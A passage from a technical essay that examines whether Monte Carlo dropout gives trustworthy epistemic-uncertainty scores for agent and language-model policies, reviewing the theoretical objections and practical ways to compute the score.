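Reinforcement learning generally does not meet this last condition, because it adjusts the policy to raise expected reward rather than the probability of a fixed record of correct actions. A common version multiplies the log-probability of each sampled action by a number that measures how much better or worse than expected the action turned out. When that number is negative, training makes the sampled action less probable, whereas maximizing a likelihood would make observed actions more probable. Carta and colleagues trained their grid-world policy with online reinforcement learning, so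 the derivation would not cover it even if it had dropout in every layer.

Methods that learn the value of each state have a different problem. They use a squared error, but the target is another uncertain estimate, the value of the next state. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that minimizing this error can remove all uncertainty from the fitted estimate even when the target is uncertain. If an independent Gaussian estimate with mean μ and variance σ² is fitted to a target with mean μ′ and variance σ′², the expected squared error is (μ − μ′)² + σ² + σ′², which is smallest at σ = 0. For example, if an agent always moves from state A to state B without a reward, A has the same value as B and that value is just as uncertain, yet this training leaves no uncertainty in A's estimated value. This would happen even if the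 family of distributions contained the true posterior.

### Repeated data

Dropout training does give the masks a reason to agree on familiar states. With squared error, the average loss over masks equals the loss of the average prediction plus the variance between masks. Cross-entropy behaves similarly, because

−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(a) ≥ −ln p̄(a),

with equality only if every mask gives the demonstrated action the same probability. Disagreement about demonstrated actions therefore costs something. But the cost is part of an average over the data, so a thousand demonstrations press for agreement no harder than ten with the same proportions.

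Osband and colleagues state this as a lemma. They consider any network trained to minimise the average of a loss over masks and data, plus a regulariser R(θ) that depends only on the parameters. Copying the whole dataset leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best parameters and the distribution over masks stay the same. A posterior would narrow, as in the toy example with two parameter settings, where a second demonstration of ASK lowered the probability of RUN from 0.18 to 0.11. They call their lemma "somewhat contrived", but they think it exposes a real defect, which is that the drop rate does not depend on the data.

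In the lemma, the regulariser stays the same size when the dataset doubles. In Gal and Ghahramani's objective, λ = q/(2Nv), so the penalty has to halve if the prior is fixed, as Foong and colleagues point out in a footnote. The lemma therefore does not apply to the derivation as written, but it does apply when a developer picks a weight decay once and keeps it as the dataset grows. In Bayesian terms, that means assuming a tighter prior every time data are added.

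Even with the penalty scaled correctly, the distribution does not narrow with more data as a posterior would. As N grows, the penalty fades, Θ settles at whatever minimises the average masked loss, and the spread between masks stops changing. A policy with a single weight shows this. Suppose one unit supplies the whole difference between the logits (the unnormalised scores) of RUN and ASK, and the difference is 2 with dropout off. At a drop rate of 0.1, the unit survives in nine masks out of ten, where the difference is rescaled to 2.22 and RUN has probability 0.902. In the tenth mask, the difference is 0 and RUN has probability 0.5. The average probability is 0.862, which has entropy 0.401 nats, and the average entropy across masks is 0.357 nats, so the score is about 0.044 nats. The amount of data behind the weight does not enter this calculation.

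The weight does depend on the data, so the table below shows the example over the course of training. RUN is the action in nine out of every ten demonstrations, the prior variance is 1, and the penalty shrinks as N grows, as the derivation requires. The last column gives the same entropy difference computed with the exact posterior for this one weight.

| Demonstrations | Weight when the unit survives | Score with dropout (nats) | Score with the exact posterior (nats) |
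|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.17 | 0.042 | 0.0005 |

The dropout score rises as data accumulate, when it should fall. With little data, the penalty keeps the weight small, so dropping the unit barely changes the output. As the data increase, the weight grows, and dropping the unit changes the output more. After 1,000 demonstrations, the score is more than eighty times too high.

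A real network would spread a decision over many units. If a hundred units each contribute 0.02 to the logit difference, the total is still 2, but the variance between masks falls a hundredfold and the score drops to about 0.0002 nats. Weight decay encourages this spreading, because a hundred small weights have a much smaller sum of squares than one large weight. Wide networks can therefore produce low scores on familiar states, but the scores are low because many units contribute to the same decision. A hundred such units would produce the same low score after ten demonstrations as after a million.

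### Learning the drop rate

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept the criticism of a fixed dropout rate. They write that, at a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which would make it fit the data badly. Gal had already advised in his thesis tuning the rate on held-out data to calibrate the uncertainty, but that requires training a new model for every candidate rate. *Concrete Dropout* avoids this by learning the rate together with the weights.

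The objective needs one term that ordinary dropout can leave out. The divergence from the prior includes the entropy of the masks, which is constant while the rate is fixed. For a layer with J units and drop rate d, the divergence is, up to a constant,

((1 − d)/2v)‖Θ‖² − J H(d), where H(d) = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d).

The entropy term pushes d towards 0.5, and the data usually push it towards 0, because fewer dropped units allow a better fit. The whole divergence is divided by N, so the effect of the data dominates as N grows. Larger layers have more mask entropy, so it takes more data to lower their dropout rates. Because a unit is either dropped or kept, a given mask does not change smoothly with the rate, which leaves gradient methods without a usable gradient. The method therefore draws each mask entry from a continuous distribution that puts most of its probability near 0 and 1 (the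 "Concrete" distribution of the title).

In a test on a noisy straight line, a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units learned dropout rates near 0.5 in every layer when trained on 10 data points. With 10,000 points, the rates were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the measured epistemic uncertainty was also lower. On handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers went to zero as the training set grew, while those in later layers changed relatively little. In another test, an agent learned to balance a pendulum on a cart using a trained model of its motion. The model's dropout rates fell from one episode to the next, and the agent matched the reward of an earlier version with a fixed rate of 0.1.

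This answers the complaint that the spread never responds to the amount of data, but the spread may still respond by the wrong amount. In the one-weight example, minimising the new objective gives a drop rate of about 0.08 after 10 demonstrations and less than one in a trillion after 100. The score is then practically zero, whereas the exact posterior gives 0.005 nats. This happens because the weight can only be 0 or its full value. The family contains no distribution concentrated in a small range around 2, so the best available choice has almost no spread. In the wide network, the drop rates were, if anything, too high, since 10,000 points are plenty to determine a straight line and the network was still dropping at least a fifth of its units. Osband and colleagues note that the method improves the approximation in the limit of much data but does not guarantee how fast it improves or how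 close it comes to exact inference.

The reply also applies only to models trained this way, which excludes a language model with a fixed dropout rate chosen to prevent overfitting.

### The shape of the mask distribution

Even with a good dropout rate, the dropout distribution r is odd for a posterior because it puts all its probability on a finite set of functions. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a regression model with ten weights and Gaussian noise, where a formula gives the exact posterior. Ten weights allow 2^10 = 1,024 masks, so dropout covered only 1,024 functions. The true function was not among them and therefore had probability zero. The divergence between the exact posterior and the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations.

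The infinite divergence is a weaker objection than it seems. A thousand samples from the exact posterior would also form a finite set that misses the true parameters, as would any ensemble. A network with many thousands of units also has more masks than anyone could run. For a policy, it matters whether the masks' predictions vary more where epistemic uncertainty is higher, which is possible even if no mask matches the true parameters.

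The complaint about where the points lie is more serious. In the two-weight example, the points are the corners of a rectangle that always has one corner at the origin. When learning moves the corner (3, −1), the corners (3, 0) and (0, −1) move with it. The distribution thus has several peaks even when the posterior has one, as it did in the regression test. Gal and Ghahramani had mentioned the peaks as a property of their approximation, without suggesting they were a flaw. Le Folgoc and colleagues consider them an artefact of the design, because their positions depend on which weights are large rather than on which alternatives are consistent with the data.

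Their last objection is that r depends on a dropout rate the user chooses, perhaps because it gives good accuracy. With no dropout, r is a single point at the best-fitting weights, and if every unit is dropped, r puts all its probability on zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest instead that dropout changes the model by giving each weight an on/off switch with a prior probability of being on. Training finds a single best value for the weights, and prediction draws the switches from their prior without updating it on the data. The one-weight example fits this description exactly, because its surviving weights of 1.24, 1.99 and 2.17 are the most probable values under the ordinary posterior, and the only randomness comes from a switch that doesn't depend on the data. The score measures how much the action reveals about such switches. *Concrete Dropout* weakens the objection by fitting the switch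 probabilities to the data, though usually with one probability for a whole layer.

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) points out that the divergence dropout training supposedly minimises, KL(r ‖ p(w | D)), is undefined. The divergence is defined only if r gives zero probability to every set of weights that has zero probability under the posterior. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior is smooth and gives every individual point zero probability, but dropout puts all its probability on such points.

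Gal and Ghahramani make the divergence finite by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. The divergence goes to infinity as the Gaussian's width shrinks to zero, but they argue that a width at the limit of computer precision adds only a large constant. Gal's thesis instead restricts both the prior and r to a finite grid of values. Hron and colleagues prove that both methods give the same limit. As the Gaussians narrow or the grid becomes finer, the divergence minus a growing constant that does not depend on Θ tends to E_r[ln(r/p)], where r is a probability and p is a density. They call this limit the quasi-KL divergence.

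The quasi-KL objective has the same gradients as the original objective, so the training procedure doesn't have to change, but its interpretation is weaker. Ordinary variational inference also gives a lower bound on ln p(D), the log-probability of the data under the whole model, which researchers can use to choose the prior. The quasi-KL objective isn't guaranteed to give such a bound, and Hron and colleagues suggest this may be why people have to set the prior for dropout by trial and error on held-out data. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL objective gives a sensible approximation to the posterior. It did in one case they could solve by hand, where they approximated a Gaussian with a lower-dimensional one and the solution kept the directions in which the original was widest. Of the objections to the Bayesian reading, this one is the closest to being resolved, because answering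 it requires a different justification for the same calculation.

### Between clusters of data

A strange-looking distribution over weights can still give sensible predictions, so Foong and colleagues examine the predictions directly. They prove that the predictions of a dropout network with one hidden layer cannot be uncertain in some regions of the input space, whatever the network's weights and drop rate.

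The proof is short. Take a network with one output, such as the logit difference between RUN and ASK, and rectified linear units, which output max(0, u) for an input u. For an input x, unit i outputs h_i(x) and contributes θ_i z_i h_i(x) to the total, where z_i is its random switch. The switches are independent, so the variances add:

Var[f(x)] = q(1 − q) Σ_i θ_i² h_i(x)².

Each h_i is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other, so its square is flat and then curves upwards, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so along the straight line between any two inputs, the sum never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends.

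Suppose the input is the size of the directory, and the demonstrations cover only very small and very large ones. If predictions under different masks agree at both ends, they must also agree at every size in between, even though the agent has seen no directories of those sizes. Foong and colleagues compared dropout with a near-exact posterior sampler and with the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, using data in two clusters. Both references gave markedly higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them, while dropout's uncertainty was about the same in both places. Convexity does allow dropout's variance to grow outside the range of the data, so dropout can do well on a test of extrapolation and still have this problem.

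Greater depth removes the limit in principle. The paper proves that a network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous average prediction and any continuous variance at the same time, at any drop rate strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that dropout is not applied to the inputs. With input dropout, the result is false at every depth, because the variance cannot be small at both of two inputs whose average predictions differ a lot.

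In practice, training did not find the good solutions. Foong and colleagues measured the ratio between the exact standard deviation and dropout's at 300 points on the line through the two clusters. Dropout was often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them, and adding layers did not help. They also started variational training from weights that already gave the right uncertainty between the clusters, and training removed it. This suggests that the problem comes at least partly from the objective, as well as from the family.

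They then used each method to select its own training data from a 14-dimensional dataset on naval propulsion. Each method started with 5 points and added 50 more, one at a time, each time taking the point with the highest uncertainty. The table gives the test error, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1.

| Hidden layers | Dropout, most uncertain points | Dropout, random points | Exact inference, most uncertain points | Exact inference, random points |
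|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing data points by dropout's uncertainty tripled the error compared with choosing at random. Foong and colleagues attribute this to clusters that the method kept sampling because dropout's uncertainty about them did not fall, even after heavy sampling. The one-weight example predicts this failure, and here it occurs in a trained network on real data. With three layers, using dropout's uncertainty reduced the error by only about a tenth, whereas exact inference reduced it by more than two thirds.

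These are small regression problems, and Foong and colleagues say that the missing uncertainty matters most when inputs have few dimensions. A language model's prompts rarely lie between two clusters in any simple sense, and its networks are far deeper than four layers, so the results do not show that dropout fails in language models. But dropout missed uncertainty in these experiments even though the variational derivation held, so the derivation does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates.

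Dropout masks behave like posterior samples in at most a weak sense. Training on demonstrations with dropout fits the masks to the data, and predictions may well vary more across masks on unfamiliar inputs. But the derivation doesn't justify trusting the size of that variation, which need not shrink as data accumulates if the dropout rate is fixed.

### A justification without a posterior

Some of these problems would matter less if the entropy difference had a non-Bayesian meaning. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) provides a frequentist one, based on how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again.

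They first work out how mutual information under an exact posterior behaves with a lot of data. For n training examples,

I ≈ (1/2n) Σ_a σ_a² / p(a),

where p(a) is the true probability of outcome a, and σ_a²/n is the variance that the predicted probability of a would have across fresh datasets. This has the same form as the small-disagreement formula for the score, ½ Σ Var[p_k(a)] / p̄(a), with variation between datasets in place of variation between masks. For the one-weight policy it gives exactly 1/(2n), in line with the 0.005 and 0.0005 nats in the table for that policy.

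The bootstrap simulates collecting the data again, which is usually impossible. It gives the existing examples random weights, retrains the model, and repeats. Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the entropy difference across bootstrapped models to the Bayesian mutual information tends to 1. Someone who rejects priors can therefore still compute the score and say what it estimates.

To connect ensembles to the theorem, Jain and Bates split the bootstrap score into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. An ordinary ensemble varies only the seed. They measured both parts in four classification tasks: two with everyday photographs, one with skin lesions, and one with news articles sorted by a small pretrained language model. The data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. An ordinary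 ensemble's score was 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed part, and it ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96). They conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger share of a sound estimate.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the data correctly and that the data can identify it, and Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions look doubtful for deep networks. When changing only the seed changes the predictions this much, training is evidently not converging on one solution. Jain and Bates also suggest that a developer who wants less uncertainty might do better to train a larger ensemble than to collect more data. If so, part of the score comes from the training procedure, which fits poorly with defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data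 could remove.

Neither part has an obvious counterpart in dropout, because masks do not reweight the training data or restart training from another seed. All of them share one Θ, from one run on one dataset. A frequentist defense of dropout would require showing that deleting units at random changes the predictions about as much as retraining does. The theorem does not address this, and the one-weight example is a counterexample for a fixed dropout rate, since the bootstrap score would fall with n while the dropout score rises.

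Jain and Bates compared two sets of scores for a small network trained on handwritten digits. They computed one set with dropout and the other by estimating, without retraining, how the parameters in the last two layers would shift if the training examples were weighted differently. The two sets were correlated, so dropout tended to flag the images whose predictions depended most on the particular training data. The dropout scores were about ten times as large. Jain and Bates suspect that the other scores are too low because their method starts from a single trained model and misses the effect of the seed. The drop rate could also explain some of the gap, because it sets the scale of the dropout scores.

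## Obtaining action distributions from a language model under dropout

The score needs one action distribution per mask. For a language model, the whole procedure is:

1. Fix the list of m actions, and decide which outputs count as each action.
2. Choose where in the network dropout acts and at what rate. Switch on only those dropout layers and leave everything else in evaluation mode.
3. Draw mask k, and keep it fixed while scoring every action.
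4. Under this mask, compute a non-negative number for each action and rescale the m numbers to sum to one. The result is p_k.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a fresh mask each time, until there are K distributions.
6. Average them to get p̄, and compute H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k).

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because standard dropout code chooses which activations to zero separately for each row of a batch. If a developer scores RUN and ASK as two rows of one batch, a different thinned network scores each action, and the resulting p_k does not belong to any single network.

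### Three ways to get the probabilities

The method that needs the least computation gives each action a label. The prompt lists "A: run the deletion command" and "B: ask the user", and the developer reads the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" and rescales them to sum to 1. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren et al., 2026) scores multiple-choice questions this way. It takes one pass per mask, however long the actions are. But the probabilities can also vary between masks because of the letters themselves. Suppose no mask favors either action, but half the masks give the letter A a probability of 0.7 whichever action it labels, and the other half give it 0.3. The score is then 0.082 nats. If the developer also runs each mask with the letters swapped and averages each action's two probabilities, every mask gives each action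 0.5 and the score is 0.

Carta and colleagues' grid-world policy instead used the text of the action itself. If action a consists of the tokens t_1, …, t_L, its summed log-probability under mask k is

s_k(a) = Σ_l ln p_k(t_l | s, t_1, …, t_{l−1}),

and p_k(a) is exp(s_k(a)) divided by the total of this quantity over all actions. Each string should include an end marker. Otherwise the probability of "delete" also includes the cases where the model would have gone on to write "delete all".

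Longer actions tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A deletion command of four tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a probability of 0.13. If the only alternative is a one-token question with probability 0.3, rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one gives the deletion 0.30. Dividing each action's log-probability by its number of tokens before rescaling raises this to 0.67, which makes the deletion the more probable action. Malinin and Gales make the same division when they compare the uncertainty of sentences of different lengths. After this division, however, p_k no longer gives the odds of the model writing one action rather than the other.

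Length normalisation also shrinks the disagreement between masks. Suppose both actions take ten tokens and are equally probable without dropout. Half the masks raise the log-probability of each RUN token by 0.1, and the other half lower it by 0.1. Summing the token log-probabilities shifts the log-odds by 1 in either direction and gives a score of 0.111 nats. Averaging them shifts the log-odds by only 0.1 and gives a score of 0.0012 nats, about ninety times smaller.

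A developer can also sample complete responses and extract an action from each. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) did this without dropout in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, for an agent that repeatedly chose between two buttons with noisy rewards. They generated 25 responses per round and computed the entropy of the valid choices. Sampling works with any output format, but using ten dropout masks with 25 responses each requires 250 generations per decision. Small samples also bias the score.

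### Temperature

Dividing the log-probabilities by a temperature T before rescaling makes every p_k sharper if T is below 1 and flatter if it is above 1. When half the masks have log-odds of 1 and half have −1, the score is 0.328 nats at T = 0.5, 0.111 at T = 1 and 0.030 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, each p_k puts all its probability on its most probable action, and the score approaches the entropy of the distribution of these top actions across masks. A threshold for asking the user is therefore only meaningful at the temperature for which the developer chose it. T = 1 is the natural choice because training fits the probabilities at that temperature to the data.

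The temperature for sampling tokens is a separate setting. Rahn and colleagues raised it until their agent no longer produced readable actions. Before that point, the agent's wording became more varied, but the spread of its choices over the two buttons hardly changed.

### Invalid outputs and different wordings

Rescaling discards the probability the model gives to text outside the list of actions. Suppose the probabilities of RUN, ASK and other text are 0.06, 0.02 and 0.92 under half the masks, and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 under the other half. After rescaling, RUN has probability 0.75 and ASK has 0.25 under every mask, so the score is 0. If the developer keeps "other text" as a third action, the score is 0.296 nats, because the total probability of the listed actions is 0.08 under half the masks and 0.80 under the other half.

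Rescaling can also overstate the disagreement between masks. Suppose every mask gives other text a probability of 0.92, and half the masks split the remaining 0.08 between RUN and ASK 99 to 1, while the other half split it 1 to 99. The score is 0.637 nats with rescaling, but 0.051 nats if other text is treated as an action. A large share of other text usually means that the prompt doesn't explain the format well, and it is better to fix the prompt before measuring uncertainty.

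Different wordings cause a similar problem. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are different token sequences but the same answer. For the log-clearing agent, the commands "rm old/\*.log" and "find old -name '\*.log' -delete" might delete the same files. If half the masks give these two commands probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other half give the reverse, the score over strings is 0.637 nats. Adding the two probabilities under each mask gives deletion a probability of 1, so the score is 0. Merging can never raise the score, so merging too little can leave the score too high, and merging commands with different effects can hide a real disagreement between masks.

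Listing only one wording per action doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose every mask gives asking a probability of 0.5 and deletion 0.5, but the "rm" wording of deletion has probability 0.495 under half the masks and 0.005 under the other half. If the action list contains just "rm" and the question, rescaling gives deletion a probability of 0.497 under some masks and 0.010 under others. The score is then 0.192 nats, even though every mask originally gave deletion the same probability.

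For free text, Liang and colleagues describe several ways to decide whether two outputs mean the same thing, including using a language model as a judge and testing whether each text implies the other. For commands, running each in a copy of the directory and comparing the results is a more direct test.

### Actions of several tokens

It is tempting to compute a score at each token and average. The chain rule of information theory shows what the token scores would have to be:

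I(A; M | s) = Σ_l I(T_l; M | s, T_1, …, T_{l−1}),

where T_l is the l-th token of the action. Each term is the information that one token gives about the mask to someone who has already seen the earlier tokens. Those earlier tokens are evidence about the mask too. After a prefix, mask k has the weight

w_k = p_k(prefix) / Σ_j p_j(prefix),

so a mask under which the prefix was probable counts for more. The correct token score is the entropy of the weighted average distribution minus the weighted average of the entropies, averaged over the prefixes that the masks produce.

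Suppose an action has two tokens, RUN or ASK followed by NOW or LATER. Half the masks give RUN and NOW a probability of 0.99 each, and the other half give each of them 0.01, whatever the first token was. The first token contributes 0.637 nats of information about which kind of mask was used. Once the first token is RUN, the masks that make RUN likely have a combined weight of 0.99. The second token then mostly repeats the same information and contributes only 0.041 nats, for a total of 0.678. If the masks were still weighted equally at the second token, it would contribute another 0.637 nats, for a total of 1.274. This is impossible, because there are only two kinds of mask and the action can carry at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information about which kind was used.

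Malinin and Gales average equally weighted token scores to approximate scores for whole sentences with little compute. They warn that this average does not converge to the sentence's mutual information, however many sentences one samples. But in their translation and speech recognition experiments, averaging the models token by token with equal weights gave slightly better predictions and more robust uncertainty estimates than averaging over whole sentences. They could not explain why. Equally weighted scores may therefore still be useful for ranking inputs.

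If the list of actions is fixed, the developer can skip all of this, multiply token probabilities to get the probability of each whole action under each mask, and apply the formula in step 6.

### One mask per response or one per token

The total of 1.274 nats would be correct if the agent drew a new mask before every token, because the two tokens would then provide information about two independent masks. But the response would no longer come from a single network that prefers both RUN and NOW. With one mask per response, RUN NOW and ASK LATER each have an average probability of 0.49, whereas with a new mask per token, all four combinations have a probability of 0.25.

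*Many Minds from One Model* (2025) therefore draws its random noise once and reuses it for the whole response. It adds this noise to the network's bias terms, and the noise takes less than a megabyte to store. The paper estimates that fixed dropout masks would take about 14 gigabytes per user for a 7-billion-parameter model, but this assumes a 16-bit entry for every weight. A mask on units is far smaller. For 32 layers of 4,096 units, it needs 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes, for each place in the layer where dropout acts.

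Standard dropout code draws a new dropout mask at every token position, including those in the prompt. The variational derivation uses one mask on the weights, so the same units should be dropped at every position. Sharing the mask across positions follows the derivation but departs from how most models with dropout were trained. I know of no way to match both the derivation and the training unless the model was also trained with shared masks.

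### Reasoning before the action

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. If R is the reasoning text, the action distribution under mask k is an average over all the texts the model might write under that mask:

p_k(a | s) = Σ_r p_k(r | s) p_k(a | s, r).

Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so the developer has to approximate. The method that takes the least compute is to generate one text with dropout off, add it to the prompt, and compute the action probabilities under every mask. This hides any disagreement between masks about the reasoning. If the text ends with "so I should ask first", almost every mask will give ASK a high probability. If the average probability of ASK is 0.99, the score cannot exceed 0.056 nats, even if half the masks would have led the model to generate a text favoring deletion.

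Holding the reasoning text fixed hides more of the variation in an agent's choices when the choice depends on that text. Rahn and colleagues stopped their agent after each token of its reasoning, generated 20 continuations, and counted how often it chose each button. Early in one run, the button probabilities shifted as the reasoning progressed. By the 17th round, the agent would have chosen the same button whatever its reasoning.

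Generating a fresh text under each mask lets the masks disagree about the reasoning, but adds something else to the score. With one text per mask, the entropy difference estimates

I(A; M, R | s) = I(A; M | s) + I(A; R | M, s).

The last term is the effect of random variation between texts under the same mask, and it can be large even with dropout off. For example, if a model without dropout generates text supporting RUN half the time and ASK the other half, then selects the supported action with probability 0.99, the score is 0.637 nats. Running the same procedure with dropout off shows how much of the score could come from variation in the text alone.

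To separate the two terms, the developer can generate several texts under each mask and average their action distributions before computing any entropy. Ten masks with ten texts each require 100 generations. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes a method for robots that takes less computation. It compares slightly altered copies of a robot's policy and gives every copy the same random input for generating movements, so that only the alterations differ. Reusing random numbers helps less with text, because two responses can diverge after the first different word.

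### Where dropout acts

Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens, and attention dropout sets some of the attention weights to zero. The model computes these weights for each prompt rather than learning them in training, so masking them is not equivalent to masking a learned weight matrix, as in the variational derivation. It is closer to hiding random parts of the prompt from random parts of the network. The score is therefore high when the decision depends on a few tokens, such as the one line in a directory listing that names the in-house tool.

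Dropout in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, removes parts of the computation instead. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, compared the two placements in 19 fine-tuned models with 4 to 355 million parameters. On true-or-false questions about whether an answer was correct, average accuracy was 79% with both dropout rates at 0.1. It fell to 59% when they raised the attention rate to 0.6, and to 54% when they raised the feed-forward rate instead. They also conclude that reasoning is robust to dropout, but accuracy on their reasoning questions was between 48% and 51% in every condition. Guessing would give 50%, so the models showed no reasoning ability that dropout could reduce.

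One of their models had exactly the same accuracy in all 100 runs with dropout at 0.1. They interpret this as stability, but the same result would occur if dropout had never been switched on. Confirming that the probabilities change between runs takes seconds and would rule out inactive dropout.

Dropout inside a LoRA adapter leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so the models sampled under different masks differ only in what fine-tuning added. Zhang and colleagues apply the mask to the adapter's components. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight rank-one matrices, and their method switches each one on or off with a learned probability. Switching off a fixed number at random did worse, and the best number depended on the task.

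They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on six question sets with Llama-3.1-8B. It was 7.0 to 17.0 percentage points for ordinary LoRA, 6.7 to 16.1 for Monte Carlo dropout and 1.8 to 7.8 for the learned masks. Averaging over dropout masks thus barely reduced the overconfidence, which suggests that those masks rarely disagreed by much. (*RewardUQ* (2026) lists both adapters and dropout among the cheaper alternatives to full ensembles for reward models, which score responses.)

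The cheapest placement is just before the output layer. The developer runs the network once, stores the final hidden values, and applies all K masks to them. For two single-token actions, let u_i be the amount that hidden value i contributes to the log-odds of RUN. At drop rate d, the variance of the log-odds across masks is

(d / (1 − d)) Σ_i u_i².

In the earlier example of a hundred units that contribute 0.02 each, the variance at d = 0.1 is 0.0044. If ten units instead contribute 1 each and eight contribute −1 each, the log-odds are the same, but the variance is 2.0. This placement therefore gives a high score when large contributions of opposite sign nearly cancel, even if the model has seen thousands of similar cases. It also misses any uncertainty in the earlier layers, because they produce the same hidden values on every pass.

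### Models trained without dropout

Most large language models were pretrained without dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, report that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, whereas the documentation of the later LLaMA models mentions no dropout. A model that sees each piece of text only once has little chance to overfit, so it needs dropout less. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and those without it were better at predicting text and on tests of grammar and question answering.

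Unlike pretraining, fine-tuning often repeats the data. Liu and colleagues used dropout for fine-tuning even when pretraining had not used it. A developer therefore has to check the training report for dropout in both stages. The model's configuration file is weaker evidence, since a dropout rate of zero there may only be the setting for running the model.

If a model was trained without dropout, switching it on after training only measures how sensitive the output is to random damage. This sensitivity may still be related to missing knowledge if the network stores familiar things more redundantly than unfamiliar ones, but there is some reason to expect that it doesn't. Liu and colleagues found that one editing method changed facts more reliably in models trained without dropout. They hypothesize that dropout makes a network store several copies of a fact, while a network trained without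 it keeps the fact in one place.

Suppose the agent has learned that the in-house tool needs its logs, but this knowledge depends on a single unit. The probability of RUN is 0.02 when the unit is present and 0.5 when it is dropped. At a drop rate of 0.1, one mask in ten removes the unit, and the score is 0.091 nats. This is higher than the score when half the masks give RUN a probability of 0.7 and half give it 0.3, even though the agent is not missing any relevant knowledge.

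Lee and Har say that Monte Carlo dropout has limited direct use on pretrained robot models because it requires dropout in training. They instead add small random matrices to the weights and keep each one fixed for a whole task. Disagreement between the altered copies predicted failures better than repeated sampling from the original model. But this method does not sample from a posterior either, and the developer chooses the size of the random changes, much like the drop rate.

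### Forced dropout in practice: *Distilling What Matters*

*Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) applies the score to large language models regardless of how they were trained. It uses the score in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". The method skips a training update when the teacher's score is high compared with its own recent scores and the student's is low compared with its own. Comparing each model only with itself avoids the problem that the score's scale differs between networks.

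To compute the score, they switch on all dropout layers, set the attention dropout rate to 0.1, run the text through the model several times, and then restore the original settings. They compute the entropy difference over the whole vocabulary at each position and average the results. This average includes disagreement about wording and weights all masks equally, so it is not the mutual information of the response.

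They recognised that the score might be constant for a model trained without dropout, and tested this on 500 texts with three masks. The score was positive for every text, ranging from 0.013 to 0.107 nats for GPT2-XL and from 0.057 to 0.239 for OPT-2.7B, and the probability of the top token changed by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. This shows that dropout was on and that the score varied between texts, but it is weak evidence of anything more, because the score is positive whenever the masks differ. GPT2-XL also belongs to a family that was trained with dropout, so it does not test whether the score is constant for models trained without it. The check did not include the newer teachers in the experiments, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2.

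A more informative test was whether the teacher was less accurate when the method rejected it. A language model graded the factual accuracy of an OpenLLaMA teacher's answers from 0 to 100. The average score was 25.2 where the method would skip the update and 28.6 elsewhere, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.06), nor was the difference in a second comparison (p = 0.26). Sengupta and colleagues therefore do not claim that the method identifies the teacher's factual errors.

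Across five teacher-student pairs, skipping updates with high scores raised the students' average overlap with reference answers by 0.5 to 2.9 points under the paper's own training loss. Under the standard distillation loss, it lowered the overlap for all five pairs, by 0.05 to 3.9 points. If a high score reliably marked bad teaching, skipping those updates should have helped under both losses. The benefit seems to depend on how the filter and the loss interact.

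Using three masks increased training time by 42% for instruction following and by 170% for code. When this takes too long, Sengupta and colleagues suggest using the entropy of a single run without dropout. They assume that each mask's distribution has almost no entropy, so nearly all of H(p̄) comes from disagreement between masks. This is false for the harmless logs, where every mask gives RUN and ASK probabilities of about 0.5 each. A single run would give an uncertainty of 0.69 nats for these logs instead of almost none.

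## Error from a finite number of masks and sampled actions

A score computed from ten masks is an estimate of the score that all possible masks would give. If the developer also has to sample actions to estimate each mask's action distribution, this adds a second source of error. Using too few masks makes the score too low on average, and sampling too few actions makes it too high.

### Too few masks

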